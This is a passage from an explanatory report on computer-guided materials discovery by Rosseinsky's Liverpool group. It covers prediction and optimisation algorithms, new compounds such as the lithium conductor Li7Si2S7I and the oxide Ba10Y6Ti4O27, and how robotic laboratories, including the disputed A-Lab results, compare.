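$$u = s + \lambda(s - k)$$

where λ is an unknown positive number. In the earlier example, *s* is 40% and *k* is 20%, and λ is 1 because the sample contained equal amounts of the two phases. The more of the unknown phase a sample contains, the smaller λ is and the less a tilted line matters.

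PICIP replaces the single value of *k* with a bell-shaped spread of possible values, whose width the chemist sets to match the likely error in the measurements. Each possible *k* gives a slightly different line through *s*, and together the lines form a cone. PICIP turns the cone into a map of how probable each composition is. For each new sample, it multiplies the new map by the old one, so only compositions that fit all the samples remain probable. It then suggests the average of the combined map as the next composition to make.

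The chemist still has to identify every known phase in the powder and estimate the relative amounts. The method also assumes only one unknown phase. With two, the cone points towards a blend of them, and the blend changes from sample to sample. The samples needn't have been made under the same furnace conditions or have finished reacting, though, because the geometry depends only on what is in the powder.

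Ritchie and colleagues tested PICIP by simulation. They took 11 known compounds from three phase fields, treated each in turn as unknown, and added random errors to the amounts that a chemist would measure. Each run began with a random composition that contained some of the hidden compound, and the researchers repeated every combination of settings 3,000 times. The best sample was typically more than 90% pure after four samples with the smallest errors, about 2% by weight, and after six with errors of about 10%.

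Making samples in batches took fewer rounds but more samples. With an error of 5%, two batches of five reached a purity of about 90%, about the same as four samples made one at a time. Batches make sense when each firing takes a long time and a furnace can hold several samples.

These are good results, but the simulation was easier than work in a real laboratory. Every simulated reaction finished, the overall composition of each sample was known exactly, and the errors had no consistent bias. In some runs the cones did not overlap, so PICIP could not suggest a composition. The researchers reported those failures separately and left them out of the purity figures. Failures were most common when the assumed error was too small, and a chemist could often fix that by widening the cones. The tests also didn't compare PICIP with a chemist drawing lines by hand, so they don't show how much work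 it saves. Ritchie and colleagues report that, in real use, PICIP had already helped to isolate a new phase in a system where competing glass formation had ruled out other methods.

### Bayesian optimisation: computing fewer compositions

PICIP saves laboratory work, but the calculations that come before it take a lot of computing time. In the Li-Sn-S-Cl search, the group ran a full structure prediction for each of the 244 compositions, including many that turned out to be hopeless. *Inferring energy-composition relationships with Bayesian optimization enhances exploration of inorganic materials* (Vasylenko, Asher and colleagues, 2023) describes a program called PhaseBO that uses the results so far to choose which composition to compute next.

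PhaseBO fits a smooth surface to the energies already calculated, starting with those of known compounds. For every other composition, the surface gives a predicted energy and an uncertainty, which is larger further from the calculated points. The program then picks the composition *x* with the highest expected improvement:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \text{average of } \max\big(0,\; E_{\text{best}} - E(x)\big)$$

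Here *E*(*x*) is the energy above the hull at *x*, *E*<sub>best</sub> is the lowest value so far, and the average is over all the energies possible at *x* under the model. A composition can score well because its predicted energy is low or very uncertain, so PhaseBO explores unfamiliar regions as well as refining promising ones. After each calculation it updates the surface and chooses again.

The researchers tested the program by running 300 searches on two phase fields whose answers they already knew. The target in each search was the composition with the lowest energy relative to the hull.

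| | Li-Sn-S-Cl | Y-Sr-Ti-O |
|---|---|---|
| Compositions available | 195 | 145 |
| Average number PhaseBO computed before finding the target | 40 | 57 |
| Number after which PhaseBO had always found it | 82 | 72 |
| Same, for a coarse grid followed by a fine one | 170 | 138 |
| Same, for random choice | 195 | 145 |

A random search would need an average of 98 calculations for Li-Sn-S-Cl and 73 for Y-Sr-Ti-O. PhaseBO cut the average by more than half in one phase field but only about a fifth in the other. The reduction probably depends on how smoothly energy varies with composition, since a compound in a narrow energy dip between two calculated points would be easy to miss.

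The fitted surface also estimates energies for compositions that are too awkward to compute directly, including Li₃.₃SnS₃.₃Cl₀.₇ itself, whose smallest whole-number formula has 83 atoms. The structure predictions in this test used cells of at most 16 atoms.

The researchers also tried PhaseBO on the unexplored phase field of lithium, magnesium, phosphorus, chlorine and bromine. After evaluating 38 compositions, it had found six within 25 meV per atom of the hull. The best, LiMg₂PCl₁₀, was 4 meV per atom above it, although it contains no bromine. All six are still candidates because the study was purely computational.

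### FUSE: starting from better guesses

Another way to save computing time is to make each structure prediction faster. The group's main program for this is FUSE. *The Flexible Unit Structure Engine (FUSE) for probe structure-based composition prediction* (Collins, Darling and Rosseinsky, 2018) introduced it to generate exact or approximate structures across a range of compositions. FUSE also provided the energies of COMGEN's lithium compositions.

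FUSE builds a pool of starting structures and then searches by basin hopping. It alters a structure, relaxes it to a nearby energy minimum, decides whether to continue from there, and repeats. A search that starts among poor structures can take a long time to reach good ones.

In *Integration of generative machine learning with the heuristic crystal structure prediction code* (2024), Collins, Sayeed and colleagues used generative AI to supply FUSE's starting structures. A generative model learns from databases of known crystals and tends to produce new structures that closely resemble them, but these are not necessarily the lowest in energy. FUSE can then move well away from them in its search. The researchers tested the combination on eight known compounds and three hypothetical ones. It took less computing time per structure than FUSE alone and found structures with lower energies.

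*Introducing physics-informed generative models for targeting structural novelty* (2025) gives an idea of how many structures a typical search tries. The researchers added AI-generated structures to FUSE's starting pool and replaced DFT with CHGNet, a machine-learning model that estimates energies much faster. FUSE stopped after trying 1,500 structures in a row without finding a lower energy. It tried 2,189 structures in total for LiNb₇N₈ and 2,852 for Rb₂Er₄O₇. This stopping rule is practical, but it might end a search before FUSE finds a better structure.

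### A search with a guarantee

In 2023 the group published a method that can prove when there is no better structure to find. *Optimality Guarantees for Crystal Structure Prediction*, by Gusev, Adamson and colleagues, divides the unit cell into a grid of points and allows atoms only at those points. This turns structure prediction into an integer program, a kind of problem that airlines and factories already solve with commercial software to plan schedules.

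For every grid point *p* and element *t*, the method has a variable *X* that can take only two values:

$$X_p^t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if an atom of element } t \text{ sits at point } p \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Before the search begins, the software calculates the energy α that each possible pair of atoms would contribute. This includes the electrical attraction or repulsion between two ions, counting all the repeats of the cell, and the short-range repulsion that stops them from overlapping. The total energy to minimise is

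$$E = \sum_{p,\,p'} \sum_{t,\,t'} \alpha_{p,p'}^{t,t'} \, X_p^t \, X_{p'}^{t'}$$

Each term counts only if both of its variables are 1, that is, if both atoms are present. Two conditions rule out impossible crystals. No point can hold more than one atom, and the number of atoms of each element must match the required number *c*:

$$\sum_t X_p^t \le 1 \quad \text{for every } p, \qquad\qquad \sum_p X_p^t = c_t \quad \text{for every } t$$

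Even the five atoms of strontium titanate, SrTiO₃, can be arranged on a grid of 64 points in about 152 million ways. The solver uses a technique called branch and cut to avoid checking them all. It first lets the variables take fractional values, as if a point could hold a third of an atom. Solving this easier problem gives a lower bound on the energy of any real arrangement. The solver then splits the problem into branches, for example according to whether a certain point holds titanium. It discards any branch whose lower bound is higher than the energy of an arrangement it has already found. When the energy of the best arrangement found matches the lowest remaining bound, the solver has proved that no better one exists on the grid. A final relaxation lets the atoms move off the grid points.

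Gusev and colleagues recovered the correct structures of five well-known materials. The one that looked hardest was a garnet, Ca₃Al₂Si₃O₁₂, with 160 atoms in its cell. The solver found the best arrangement and proved it optimal in one second on a desktop computer, and the atoms moved by only about 0.3 ångströms on average during relaxation. The energy sum also suits quantum annealers, which are quantum machines specialised for this kind of problem, and the researchers used one to solve four simple structures.

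The guarantee is real but depends on several assumptions:

- The energy of the crystal is a sum over pairs of ions, which suits ionic solids but is much cruder than DFT.
- The researchers have chosen the right size and shape of unit cell, and the right number of atoms in it.
- The grid is fine enough for the best arrangement on it to relax into the true structure.
- The crystal has at least the symmetry that the researchers impose.

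In these tests, the researchers took the cell sizes and symmetries from the known structures, which were all cubic. They found that the cell size did not have to be exact and that the grid mattered more. For the spinel MgAl₂O₄ on a coarse grid, the lowest-energy arrangement relaxed into the wrong structure, and they had to relax the four lowest-energy arrangements to find the right one.

Much of the speed comes from symmetry, because placing one atom also places all its equivalents. With its full symmetry, the garnet had only 62 distinct grid points to fill. A 135-atom cell of strontium titanate took two seconds with full symmetry but nearly two hours with less. Nobody knows the symmetry of an undiscovered compound in advance, so a chemist would have to try many possibilities or search without using symmetry.

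In *Crystal structure prediction using graph neural combinatorial optimization*, Gerolymatos, Brubaker and colleagues (2026) gave the exact solver 24 hours per problem without using symmetry. On the six larger cells, its final energies were 4% to 15% short of those of the known structures. Some of that gap may come from the grid, and the researchers did not relax the results. Still, even the 4% gap for yttrium oxide is about 1 eV per atom, 20 times the 50 meV that the group uses to judge whether a composition is worth making.

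Gerolymatos and colleagues instead use a neural network that learns to place the atoms by lowering the same energy sum. It did better than the exact solver on three of the six larger cells and about as well on the others, and it was the only method to find the correct arrangement for a 40-atom cell of strontium titanate. It doesn't prove that its answers are the best possible, but the researchers see its main use as producing probe structures, which don't need that proof.

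## Which new materials has the method produced?

Rosseinsky's group has used its software to help find a few new materials since 2017. The most important is Li₇Si₂S₇I, a solid electrolyte that conducts lithium about as well as the liquids in today's batteries. The others include two oxides with complicated new structures and a third that conducts heat as poorly as any on record.

### The idea behind Li₇Si₂S₇I

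In a lithium-ion conductor, lithium ions hop between gaps in a fairly rigid scaffold of anions. The shapes of the gaps depend on how the anions pack together. In many solids they pack like equal-sized balls, as atoms do in pure metals, and there are only a few simple ways to do that. Intermetallics, which are compounds of two metals, have much more varied packings. In *Superionic lithium transport via multiple coordination environments defined by two-anion packing*, Han, Vasylenko and colleagues (2024) set out to copy that variety in a lithium conductor.

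Antypov and colleagues give two more reasons why the chemists looked at intermetallics. In three of the leading families of lithium conductors, the anions pack in ways related to intermetallic structures. Some intermetallics also absorb hydrogen, which moves quickly through the gaps between the metal atoms. The chemists hypothesised that two kinds of anion could take the places of the two metals, and that lithium would then move through the gaps as hydrogen does.

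This led the chemists to seek a phase field with lithium, two anions, and a fourth element to hold the anions in place. It was also why they preferred Li-Si-S-I, ninth in the autoencoder's ranking, to the top-ranked Li-Si-S-Cl. Sulphide and chloride ions both have radii of about 1.8 ångströms, so they can easily take each other's places, as they do in the group's earlier conductor, Li₃.₃SnS₃.₃Cl₀.₇. Iodide ions have a radius of about 2.2 ångströms and were more likely to occupy separate positions from the sulphide, as the two metals do in an intermetallic.

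The software therefore had no part in the central idea. It mainly confirmed that Li-Si-S-I resembled productive phase fields, then used probe structures to show which proportions had low enough energies to be worth trying. In Dumé's *Solid-state battery electrolyte makes a fast lithium-ion conductor* (2024), Rosseinsky similarly said that "the final decisions were always made by the researchers and not the software".

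### What the chemists made

The new compound forms from three simpler ones:

$$3\,\mathrm{Li_2S} + 2\,\mathrm{SiS_2} + \mathrm{LiI} \rightarrow \mathrm{Li_7Si_2S_7I}$$

The chemists ground the powders together, sealed them in an evacuated quartz tube and heated them at 450 °C for two days. They then ground and heated the product again to get a pure sample. The batch weighed less than a gram.

The structure matched the hypothesis well. Sulphide and iodide ions occupy separate positions in layers, forming a net of triangles and squares. The atoms in the intermetallic NiZr form the same net, but nickel and zirconium are distributed differently across its positions. The stacked layers leave gaps of many shapes, and lithium occupies 15 distinct kinds. Some are surrounded by four anions and others by six, in various mixtures of sulphide and iodide.

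*Superionic lithium mobility in low symmetry Li7Si2S7I polymorph* (Han, Collins and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group, reports a measured conductivity of 0.0101 ± 0.0004 siemens per centimetre at room temperature. That is right at the 0.01 threshold for solid-state batteries, roughly the level that liquid electrolytes reach.

A rough calculation shows why conductivity matters so much. An electrolyte resists the flow of ions, and a battery loses some of its voltage in overcoming that resistance. For a layer of thickness *L* and conductivity σ, carrying a current *j* through each square centimetre, the loss is

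$$V = \frac{jL}{\sigma}$$

At a current of 0.001 amps per square centimetre, the voltage loss across a layer of Li₇Si₂S₇I 0.005 centimetres thick is about 0.0005 volts, which is negligible. A pressed pellet of Li₃.₃SnS₃.₃Cl₀.₇ of the same thickness would lose about 2 volts, more than half of what a typical lithium-ion cell supplies.

By this calculation, a conductivity of 0.001 would also be enough for a thin layer between the electrodes. The stricter threshold matters more inside the electrodes, where the electrolyte fills narrow, winding spaces between grains of other materials, and it matters most during fast charging. Li₇Si₂S₇I has an advantage over a liquid of equal conductivity because lithium ions carry all of its current. In a liquid electrolyte, negative ions also move, and their share of the current doesn't help charge the battery.

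The researchers also tested the material in a working battery cell, according to the University of Liverpool's *Li ion conductor discovery unlocks new direction for sustainable batteries*. At the low current they used, a full charge would take about a day, so the test showed that the material can work in a battery but did not show that it allows fast charging.

### The rule it challenged

Before this discovery, chemists generally thought that lithium moves fastest when its surroundings hardly change along the way. A lithium ion with four neighbours usually has a different energy from one with six. If a route passes through both kinds of site, lithium tends to get stuck in the lower-energy sites. Chemists therefore looked for fast conductors among structures whose sites were as alike as possible. Han and colleagues argue that this restricted the search to a small part of chemistry.

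Li₇Si₂S₇I conducts lithium ions well, although under the rule a material with 15 kinds of lithium site should conduct poorly. In simulations of the moving ions, the group found 162 different hops between sites. The sites differ in shape, but the anions around them keep the energy barriers for all these hops low. This may explain the good conduction, because a lithium ion with so many easy routes is unlikely to get trapped.

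One counterexample is enough to show that fast conduction doesn't require similar sites, but it doesn't establish that variety helps, because another structure with 15 kinds of site might have a few high barriers that block the lithium ions. The old rule also still fits most of the best lithium conductors. But researchers looking for new electrolytes needn't reject a structure just because its lithium sites differ, which leaves many more structures to try.

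### Replacing silicon and iodine

When Li₇Si₂S₇I cools below room temperature, the lithium settles into fewer of its 15 kinds of site and the conductivity drops. Han, Daniels and colleagues reduced this problem by replacing some of the silicon with germanium, which forms slightly larger ions of the same charge (*Enhancement of Low Temperature Superionic Conductivity by Suppression of Li Site Ordering*, 2024).

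The group replaced up to 60% of the silicon with germanium. Antypov and colleagues give the limit as 55%, close to the 56% in the single crystal whose structure the group determined. The germanium expanded the crystal slightly and opened up a sixteenth kind of lithium site. Lithium occupied all 16 kinds down to 30 kelvin (−243 °C) and remained highly mobile down to 200 kelvin (−73 °C).

At 30 °C, the version with the most germanium had a conductivity of 0.0102 siemens per centimetre, essentially the same as the original. The improvement is therefore in the cold, where it could help an electric car in winter, but germanium is much scarcer than silicon. Chemists have long improved known crystals by swapping similar elements in this way. Antypov and colleagues see the germanium version as an example of why new structures are valuable, because even if a newly discovered material is not the best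 of its kind, chemists can try to improve it.

In the 2026 paper, the group replaced some of the iodine with chlorine. Crystals grown in a molten mixture of lithium chloride and lithium iodide had the composition Li₇Si₂S₇I₀.₈₉Cl₀.₁₁ and a new structure. The sulphide and halide ions formed the same net as before, but the silicon atoms occupied different gaps in it. The structure again had 16 kinds of lithium site.

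Simulations gave this material a conductivity of 0.019 ± 0.007 siemens per centimetre. The same kind of simulation gave 0.023 for the original Li₇Si₂S₇I, more than twice the measured value. If the simulations overestimate both materials by the same factor, the true figure for the new one is a little over 0.008. Nobody has measured the new material's conductivity, because the chemists could make only crystals of it and not a pure powder. They tried a range of compositions and temperatures, but the original structure formed every time.

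This is the best-documented of the group's recent materials, but it is more useful as evidence for the original hypothesis than as an electrolyte. The predicted conductivity hardly changed although the silicon moved, which suggests that the network of anions is what lets lithium move quickly. The chemists found the material while varying a known compound, so it provides little evidence of how well the ranking or the structure prediction works.

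### Two structures that no program predicted

In *Accelerated discovery of two crystal structure types*, Collins, Dyer and colleagues (2017) used probe structures to search for new materials among yttrium, strontium, calcium, gallium and oxygen. The search led to two new phases on either side of the best probe structure, years before Li₇Si₂S₇I and four years before the group published its autoencoder.

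One of these phases has a structure far from anything a program could reasonably predict. It is related to perovskite, the simple structure of barium titanate, which has five atoms in its unit cell. ISIS Neutron and Muon Source's *A computer-generated roadmap to new materials* (2019) describes the new phase as a 64-fold superstructure of perovskite, in which the repeating unit spans 64 of those small cells and has 102 distinct atomic sites. The chemists needed X-ray, electron and high-resolution neutron measurements to determine the structure. Even then, diffraction couldn't distinguish the yttrium ions from the strontium ions, which have the same number of electrons.

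The computer identified where to look, and did this well in a phase field with five elements and a huge range of possible proportions. The chemists chose the elements, made the samples and solved the structures. Collins and colleagues present the two phases as new kinds of structure, so this case is evidence that the method can find unfamiliar crystals, but not that it can find useful ones.

### An oxide that hardly conducts heat

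*Discovery of a Low Thermal Conductivity Oxide Guided by Probe Structure Prediction* (Collins, Daniels and colleagues, 2021) describes a search for an oxide that conducts heat poorly. The search led to Ba₁₀Y₆Ti₄O₂₇. Materials that conduct heat poorly can protect hot machine parts and are useful in thermoelectric devices, which turn a temperature difference into electricity.

The researchers compared two phase fields, yttrium-strontium-titanium-oxygen and yttrium-barium-titanium-oxygen. Probe structures showed no promising new compositions in the strontium field but two promising regions in the barium field. To choose between these regions, the researchers trained machine-learning models to estimate thermal conductivity from composition alone. The models predicted averages of 7 watts per metre per kelvin for one region and 16 for the other, and they chose the region with the lower average.

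The choice meant accepting a less stable target. The three compositions at the corners of the chosen region had energies 42, 61 and 62 millielectronvolts per atom above the convex hull, while the most stable new composition, at 19, was outside the region. A strict cut-off of 50, the group's rule of thumb in the Li-Sn-S-Cl search, would have excluded two of the three corner compositions.

The chemists began with two of the corner compositions and got mixed powders whose X-ray patterns included unfamiliar peaks. Using an electron microscope that measures the composition of single grains, they found a new phase and worked out roughly what it contained. To isolate it, they had to try another 30 compositions and carefully adjust the heating time, temperature and cooling rate, because the phase is metastable.

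Its thermal conductivity at room temperature was 0.715 watts per metre per kelvin, lower than that of window glass and about half that of Ba₆Y₂Ti₄O₁₇, the only distinct compound of these four elements previously known. The average conductivity that the models predicted for the region was about ten times too high. The models had ranked the two regions usefully, which was all the researchers needed, but they did not predict how exceptionally low the material's conductivity would be.

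The value is low because of the material's structure, which the models could not take into account. Heat travels through an insulating crystal as vibrations of the atoms, which can travel a long way when the atoms form a regular pattern. In Ba₁₀Y₆Ti₄O₂₇, the pattern along one direction nearly repeats every four units, but never exactly. This irregularity scatters some vibrations and confines others to small groups of atoms, so heat moves through the material much as it does through a glass.

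Collins and colleagues call the structure of Ba₁₀Y₆Ti₄O₂₇ "aperiodic" and write that it "can be considered as a quasicrystal". Quasicrystals are ordered solids whose patterns never repeat exactly, and the most famous ones have symmetries, such as fivefold rotation, that are impossible in a repeating crystal. Ba₁₀Y₆Ti₄O₂₇ has no such symmetry, but the researchers argue that it still qualifies under the International Union of Crystallography's definition. They also argue that it is the first oxide anyone has proposed as a quasicrystal in bulk rather than at an interface.

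The group was less cautious by 2025, when Antypov and colleagues described the material simply as "the first bulk oxide quasicrystal" and called its thermal conductivity a record low for an oxide. The original 2021 paper says that the conductivity equals the lowest reported value. The 2021 wording is safer on both points, because the classification depends on which definition is used and a molybdenum oxide, Mo₁₈O₅₂, has a comparably low thermal conductivity.

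### Other recent materials

Gulay, Zanella and colleagues (2024), in *Navigation through high-dimensional chemical space*, found two new compounds of barium, yttrium, silicon and oxygen, a combination of elements that chemists had already studied extensively. They found Ba₅Y₁₃[SiO₄]₈O₈.₅ by measuring what was in each sample and using the results to guide further work. For Ba₃Y₂[Si₂O₇]₂, whose ingredients tended to form a glass, they used an algorithm to choose each successive target composition. This is probably the glass-forming system in which Ritchie and colleagues reported that PICIP had helped.

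The group has also moved into materials for solar cells. Diamond Light Source, Britain's national synchrotron X-ray facility, lists a March 2026 paper by Kuthanazhi, Banerjee and colleagues on two new copper-tin compounds that might absorb sunlight. They are chalco-halides, which combine an anion such as sulphide with one such as iodide, so like Li₇Si₂S₇I they contain two kinds of anion. Vasylenko and Ritchie, who helped to develop the autoencoder and PICIP, are among the authors, but that alone doesn't show that either tool led to the compounds.

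### Does the method make discovery faster?

The group and its funders have promised faster materials discovery for years. The 2017 paper has "accelerated" in its title and predicts that the approach "will accelerate" discovery. *Integration of Computation and Experiment for Accelerated Materials Discovery*, a grant summary from Britain's public research funder, UKRI, says the work is expected to deliver new materials much faster. Rosseinsky's University of Liverpool profile also describes a method that aims to accelerate materials design. None of these sources gives a figure for the speedup.

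A fair test would give the same phase fields to chemists with and without the software, then compare how many new phases each group found and how long it took. In a simpler test, one team would make samples from both highly ranked and poorly ranked fields without knowing which was which. None of the group's studies described here included either test, so they provide no controlled comparison to support the claimed acceleration. The savings the group measured with PhaseBO and PICIP come from reruns of solved problems and from simulated samples.

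An outsider can't calculate the method's success rate from the discoveries alone, because that also requires knowing how many promising phase fields the chemists tried without finding anything.

Ba₁₀Y₆Ti₄O₂₇ is perhaps the best indirect evidence that the software helps. Other chemists had thoroughly studied combinations of barium, yttrium, titanium and oxygen, and their thermodynamic models were consistent with just one compound containing all four. Antypov and colleagues say the calculations gave the researchers the confidence to try a wider range of furnace conditions, which led them to isolate the new phase. Such confidence helps when a search takes dozens of samples, but a team that was equally persistent for some other reason might also have found the compound. Gulay and colleagues' Ba₅Y₁₃[SiO₄]₈O₈.₅ shows that chemists can find a new compound in a well-studied field by following clues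 in their samples. Antypov and colleagues acknowledge that no discovery can be shown to have only one possible route.

Any time saved would also come only from choosing the elements and proportions, which the software helps with. People still have to purify the new phase, solve its structure and measure its properties. The Li₇Si₂S₇I paper has 22 authors and the Ba₁₀Y₆Ti₄O₂₇ paper has 19, many of them specialists in those later stages. To discover materials much faster, a company would have to speed up the laboratory work as well.

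## How much of the laboratory work can robots do?

Robots can already weigh, mix, heat and X-ray some ceramic powders with little human help, but people still have to work out what many of the samples contain. IP Group's announcement credits Matter Machine with "automated experimentation", but does not name a machine or say how many samples it can make. Rosseinsky's group has published the closest match, a partly automated way of making oxides. Other laboratories have automated more of the work, including one in the same chemistry department, but there is no public evidence that Matter Machine owns or uses their systems.

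### Making a ceramic powder

Rosseinsky's group usually makes its materials by solid-state synthesis, in which powders react in a furnace, mostly without melting. A chemist working by hand goes through six steps:

1. **Weighing.** The chemist weighs out the ingredients, often oxides or carbonates, in the chosen proportions.
2. **Mixing.** The chemist grinds them together, because atoms move slowly through solids and the grains react mainly where they touch.
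3. **Heating.** The mixture goes into a furnace for hours or days.
4. **Grinding.** The chemist grinds the product to bring unreacted grains into contact, then heats it again, sometimes several times.
5. **X-ray diffraction.** An instrument records the angles at which the powder scatters X-rays.
6. **Analysis.** The chemist works out which phases would produce that pattern.

Liquids are much easier to automate than powders. A pump can measure liquids accurately, and dissolved ingredients mix by themselves, whereas powders clump, stick to surfaces and flow at different rates. Nowak and Przekop (2026), in *High-Throughput Methods in Materials Science (Part I)*, point out that automated liquid handling became standard in chemistry and pharmacology decades ago, but it is still difficult to mix powders evenly and get a consistent grain size.

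Some solids can be made from liquids. In *A proxy for oxygen storage capacity from high-throughput screening*, researchers used a liquid-handling robot to make 333 compositions of cerium-zirconium oxide by precipitating them from solution. The method works only if the ingredients dissolve and then come out of solution together, and the researchers still had to dry, grind and heat the product.

Robots can't speed up the reactions. The two-day heating of Li₇Si₂S₇I, for example, would still take two days in an automated laboratory, although several furnaces could run at once.

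### The oxide workflow from Rosseinsky's group

In *A high throughput synthetic workflow for solid state synthesis of oxides*, Hampson, Smith and colleagues (2024) avoid the difficulty of handling powders by suspending them in water. A person first mills each ingredient into a slurry. A liquid-handling robot then mixes the slurries in the chosen ratios and puts small portions into 12-well plastic trays. People freeze-dry the trays, press them and put them in a furnace, where the plastic burns away and leaves 12 pellets in their original positions. The pellets are set in resin, and an X-ray instrument scans them one after another overnight.

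Robots do only the dispensing, mixing and scanning. Much of the remaining saving comes from handling 12 samples at a time. The researchers kept some steps manual so that they could inspect the samples and change the temperature or the furnace atmosphere.

In the first large trial, the robots made 48 compositions of barium, yttrium, tin and oxygen and heated each at four temperatures, producing 192 pellets in three weeks. That is 16 compositions a week, within the 10 to 20 that Hampson and colleagues estimate an undergraduate researcher could make by hand. The robots helped by making samples at more temperatures and by saving people's time, since the researcher was new to the process and was also doing other work.

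The workflow could run much faster than this. The robot could dispense 480 samples a day, but the X-ray instrument could scan only 48. At 48 scans a day, scanning the 30 extra compositions that chemists tried while isolating Ba₁₀Y₆Ti₄O₂₇ would take two and a half days, even with four temperatures for each.

Each batch takes eight days from milling to analysis, a delay that matters more when each result is needed to choose the next sample. In simulations, PICIP needed four samples tested one at a time, which would take 32 days in the laboratory. Two batches of five did about as well and would take 16 days. Hampson and colleagues think faster freezing and a quicker-setting resin could cut the time per batch to four working days.

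The researchers found no new phases in the trial with barium, yttrium and tin. In a follow-up, they showed that yttrium can replace 56% of the tin in a known compound, above the previously reported limit of 50%. They also made 149 pellets from niobium, aluminium, phosphorus and oxygen, and detected several known compounds. These results show that the workflow is reliable, but not yet that it finds new phases.

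Using water also limits which materials the workflow can make. Phosphorus pentoxide dissolves, so the workflow could not cover about a fifth of the niobium-aluminium-phosphorus-oxygen field, and magnesium and lanthanum slurries thicken in storage. This version of the workflow could not have made Li₇Si₂S₇I, the group's most important material, because its sulphide ingredients react with water. Hampson and colleagues suggest using another liquid, but they would have to adapt the milling, dispensing and drying equipment.

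### The three-robot workflow from Cooper's group

Andrew Cooper, another chemist at Liverpool, has gone further in replacing manual handling. *Modular, multi-robot integration of laboratories* (Lunt, Fakhruldeen and colleagues, 2023) describes a 12-step workflow led by Cooper and Samantha Chong. One robot dispenses solutions and lets them evaporate to leave crystals. A mobile robot carries the vials to a two-armed robot, which grinds the crystals and prepares them for X-ray diffraction. The mobile robot takes them to the X-ray instrument, opens its doors and loads them.

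Once the crystals have grown, the robots take nine hours to process a rack of eight samples, including eight hours of X-ray scans. Lunt and colleagues estimate that a person would take about as long, but that the robots could process 168 samples a week, compared with a person's 40. The difference comes entirely from the robots working round the clock, seven days a week. The estimate assumes three racks a day, so the X-ray instrument would run constantly and the robots would have to prepare each rack while the previous one was being scanned. The researchers demonstrated the process on single racks but did not run it continuously for a week.

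The researchers tested the workflow on the organic compounds benzimidazole and ROY, which is used to make an antipsychotic drug. Neither needed a furnace, and the robots didn't have to weigh out and mix several powders, so the workflow automates only the later steps of making a ceramic.

Rosseinsky is not among the authors. Cooper's work shows that Liverpool has people who know how to build such systems, but it is not evidence of what Matter Machine owns or can do.

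### The A-Lab and its 41 compounds

The best-known attempt to automate the whole process is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In November 2023 its builders reported that it had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. They have since corrected the figures in their paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), to 36 compounds from 57 targets.

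The researchers chose targets calculated to lie on the convex hull or within 10 meV per atom of it. For each, software trained on 33,343 published procedures suggested up to five recipes. Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol into a slurry, heated them for four hours, ground the product and put it in an X-ray instrument.

When less than half the product was the target, another program suggested different ingredients based on the compounds that had formed along the way. It avoided routes through very stable intermediates, which leave little energy to drive the last reaction. For CaFe₂P₂O₉, it found a route whose last step released 77 meV per atom instead of 8, and the yield rose by about 70%.

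The A-Lab automated more of the work than either Liverpool system:

| Step | Rosseinsky's group | Cooper's group | A-Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring ingredients | People prepare slurries, robot dispenses them | Robot dispenses a solution in one of two tests | Robot |
| Mixing | Robot | Not needed | Robot |
| Heating | People load the furnace | Not needed | Robot loads the furnace |
| Grinding after synthesis | Not part of the workflow | Robot | Robot |
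| X-ray diffraction | People mount the samples, instrument scans them | Robot | Robot |
| Analysis | People, using software | People, using software | Software, later checked by people |

People still had to refill the A-Lab's ingredients, clean its sample holders and deal with faults. The lab worked in open air, and its builders excluded sulphides because they are hard to handle, so Li₇Si₂S₇I would have been outside its range too.

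The A-Lab's robots tried 353 recipes, of which 30% produced their target. Of the 17 targets they failed to make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. The researchers made two of the 17 by regrinding the products by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. A chemist would often try this, but the A-Lab's software was not able to select it.

*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises a critique by Leeman and colleagues, who re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds the robots had made was new. About two-thirds were more likely to be known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, in which elements share sites at random. Most of the others had already been reported. Other groups reached similar conclusions.

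The A-Lab's builders, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, responded in a 2026 *Author Correction* that by "new" they had meant new to their prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake, leaving 40 reported successes among 57 targets. They then reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, with outside reviewers checking the work, and confirmed 36 of the 40. They judged the other four inconclusive because known phases could also explain the patterns.

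The correction does not rebut the main criticism. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, but Leeman and colleagues count it as a known material and therefore a failure. The corrected paper also acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. The A-Lab's results are good evidence that robots can carry out solid-state synthesis and often make an intended compound, but not that they can discover new ones. The original figures still appear in later work, such as *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* (Brown, Soni and colleagues, 2026).

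### Why X-ray patterns are hard to interpret

The A-Lab ran for 17 days, but its builders published the corrected count more than two years later. Such disputes arise partly because an ordered crystal and a disordered one can have almost identical X-ray patterns.

Imagine a row of atoms that alternates between elements A and B. The pattern repeats every two atoms. If A and B are mixed at random, every site is the same on average, so the pattern repeats every atom. The longer repeat of the ordered row produces extra X-ray peaks, and chemists look for these to tell the two apart. An atom scatters X-rays roughly in proportion to its number of electrons, *Z*, so in this simple row the strength of an extra peak relative to a main one is about

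$$\frac{I_{\text{extra}}}{I_{\text{main}}} \approx \left(\frac{Z_A - Z_B}{Z_A + Z_B}\right)^2$$

For molybdenum (42 electrons) and iridium (77), the extra peak is about a twelfth as strong as the main one and is easy to see. For iron (26) and cobalt (27), it is about 2,800 times weaker than the main peak and would usually disappear into the background.

Di Gianluca and colleagues encountered both situations when they tried to make 34 predicted compounds. In a compound of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium, a predicted peak was missing, so they could tell that the molybdenum and iridium were mixed. In two compounds of aluminium, iron and cobalt, they could not determine whether the iron and cobalt were ordered. In ten of the 34 cases, the predicted order was absent or impossible to confirm, and in another four the researchers could not tell what had formed.

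Showing that a compound is new is a separate problem. Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to exclude known compounds, mainly by checking databases, but a later literature search showed that three of their targets had already been made. One was in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, although the database they used to select targets listed it as theoretical. An automated laboratory that relied on the same labels would have counted it as new.

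Mixed powders are even harder to analyse. When Lunt and colleagues compared a mixture of two forms of ROY with 264 predicted structures, the software's best match was wrong, and it ranked the correct structure for one of the forms ninth. Szymanski and colleagues say the A-Lab's software usually identifies the main phase correctly but may not identify everything in a mixture.

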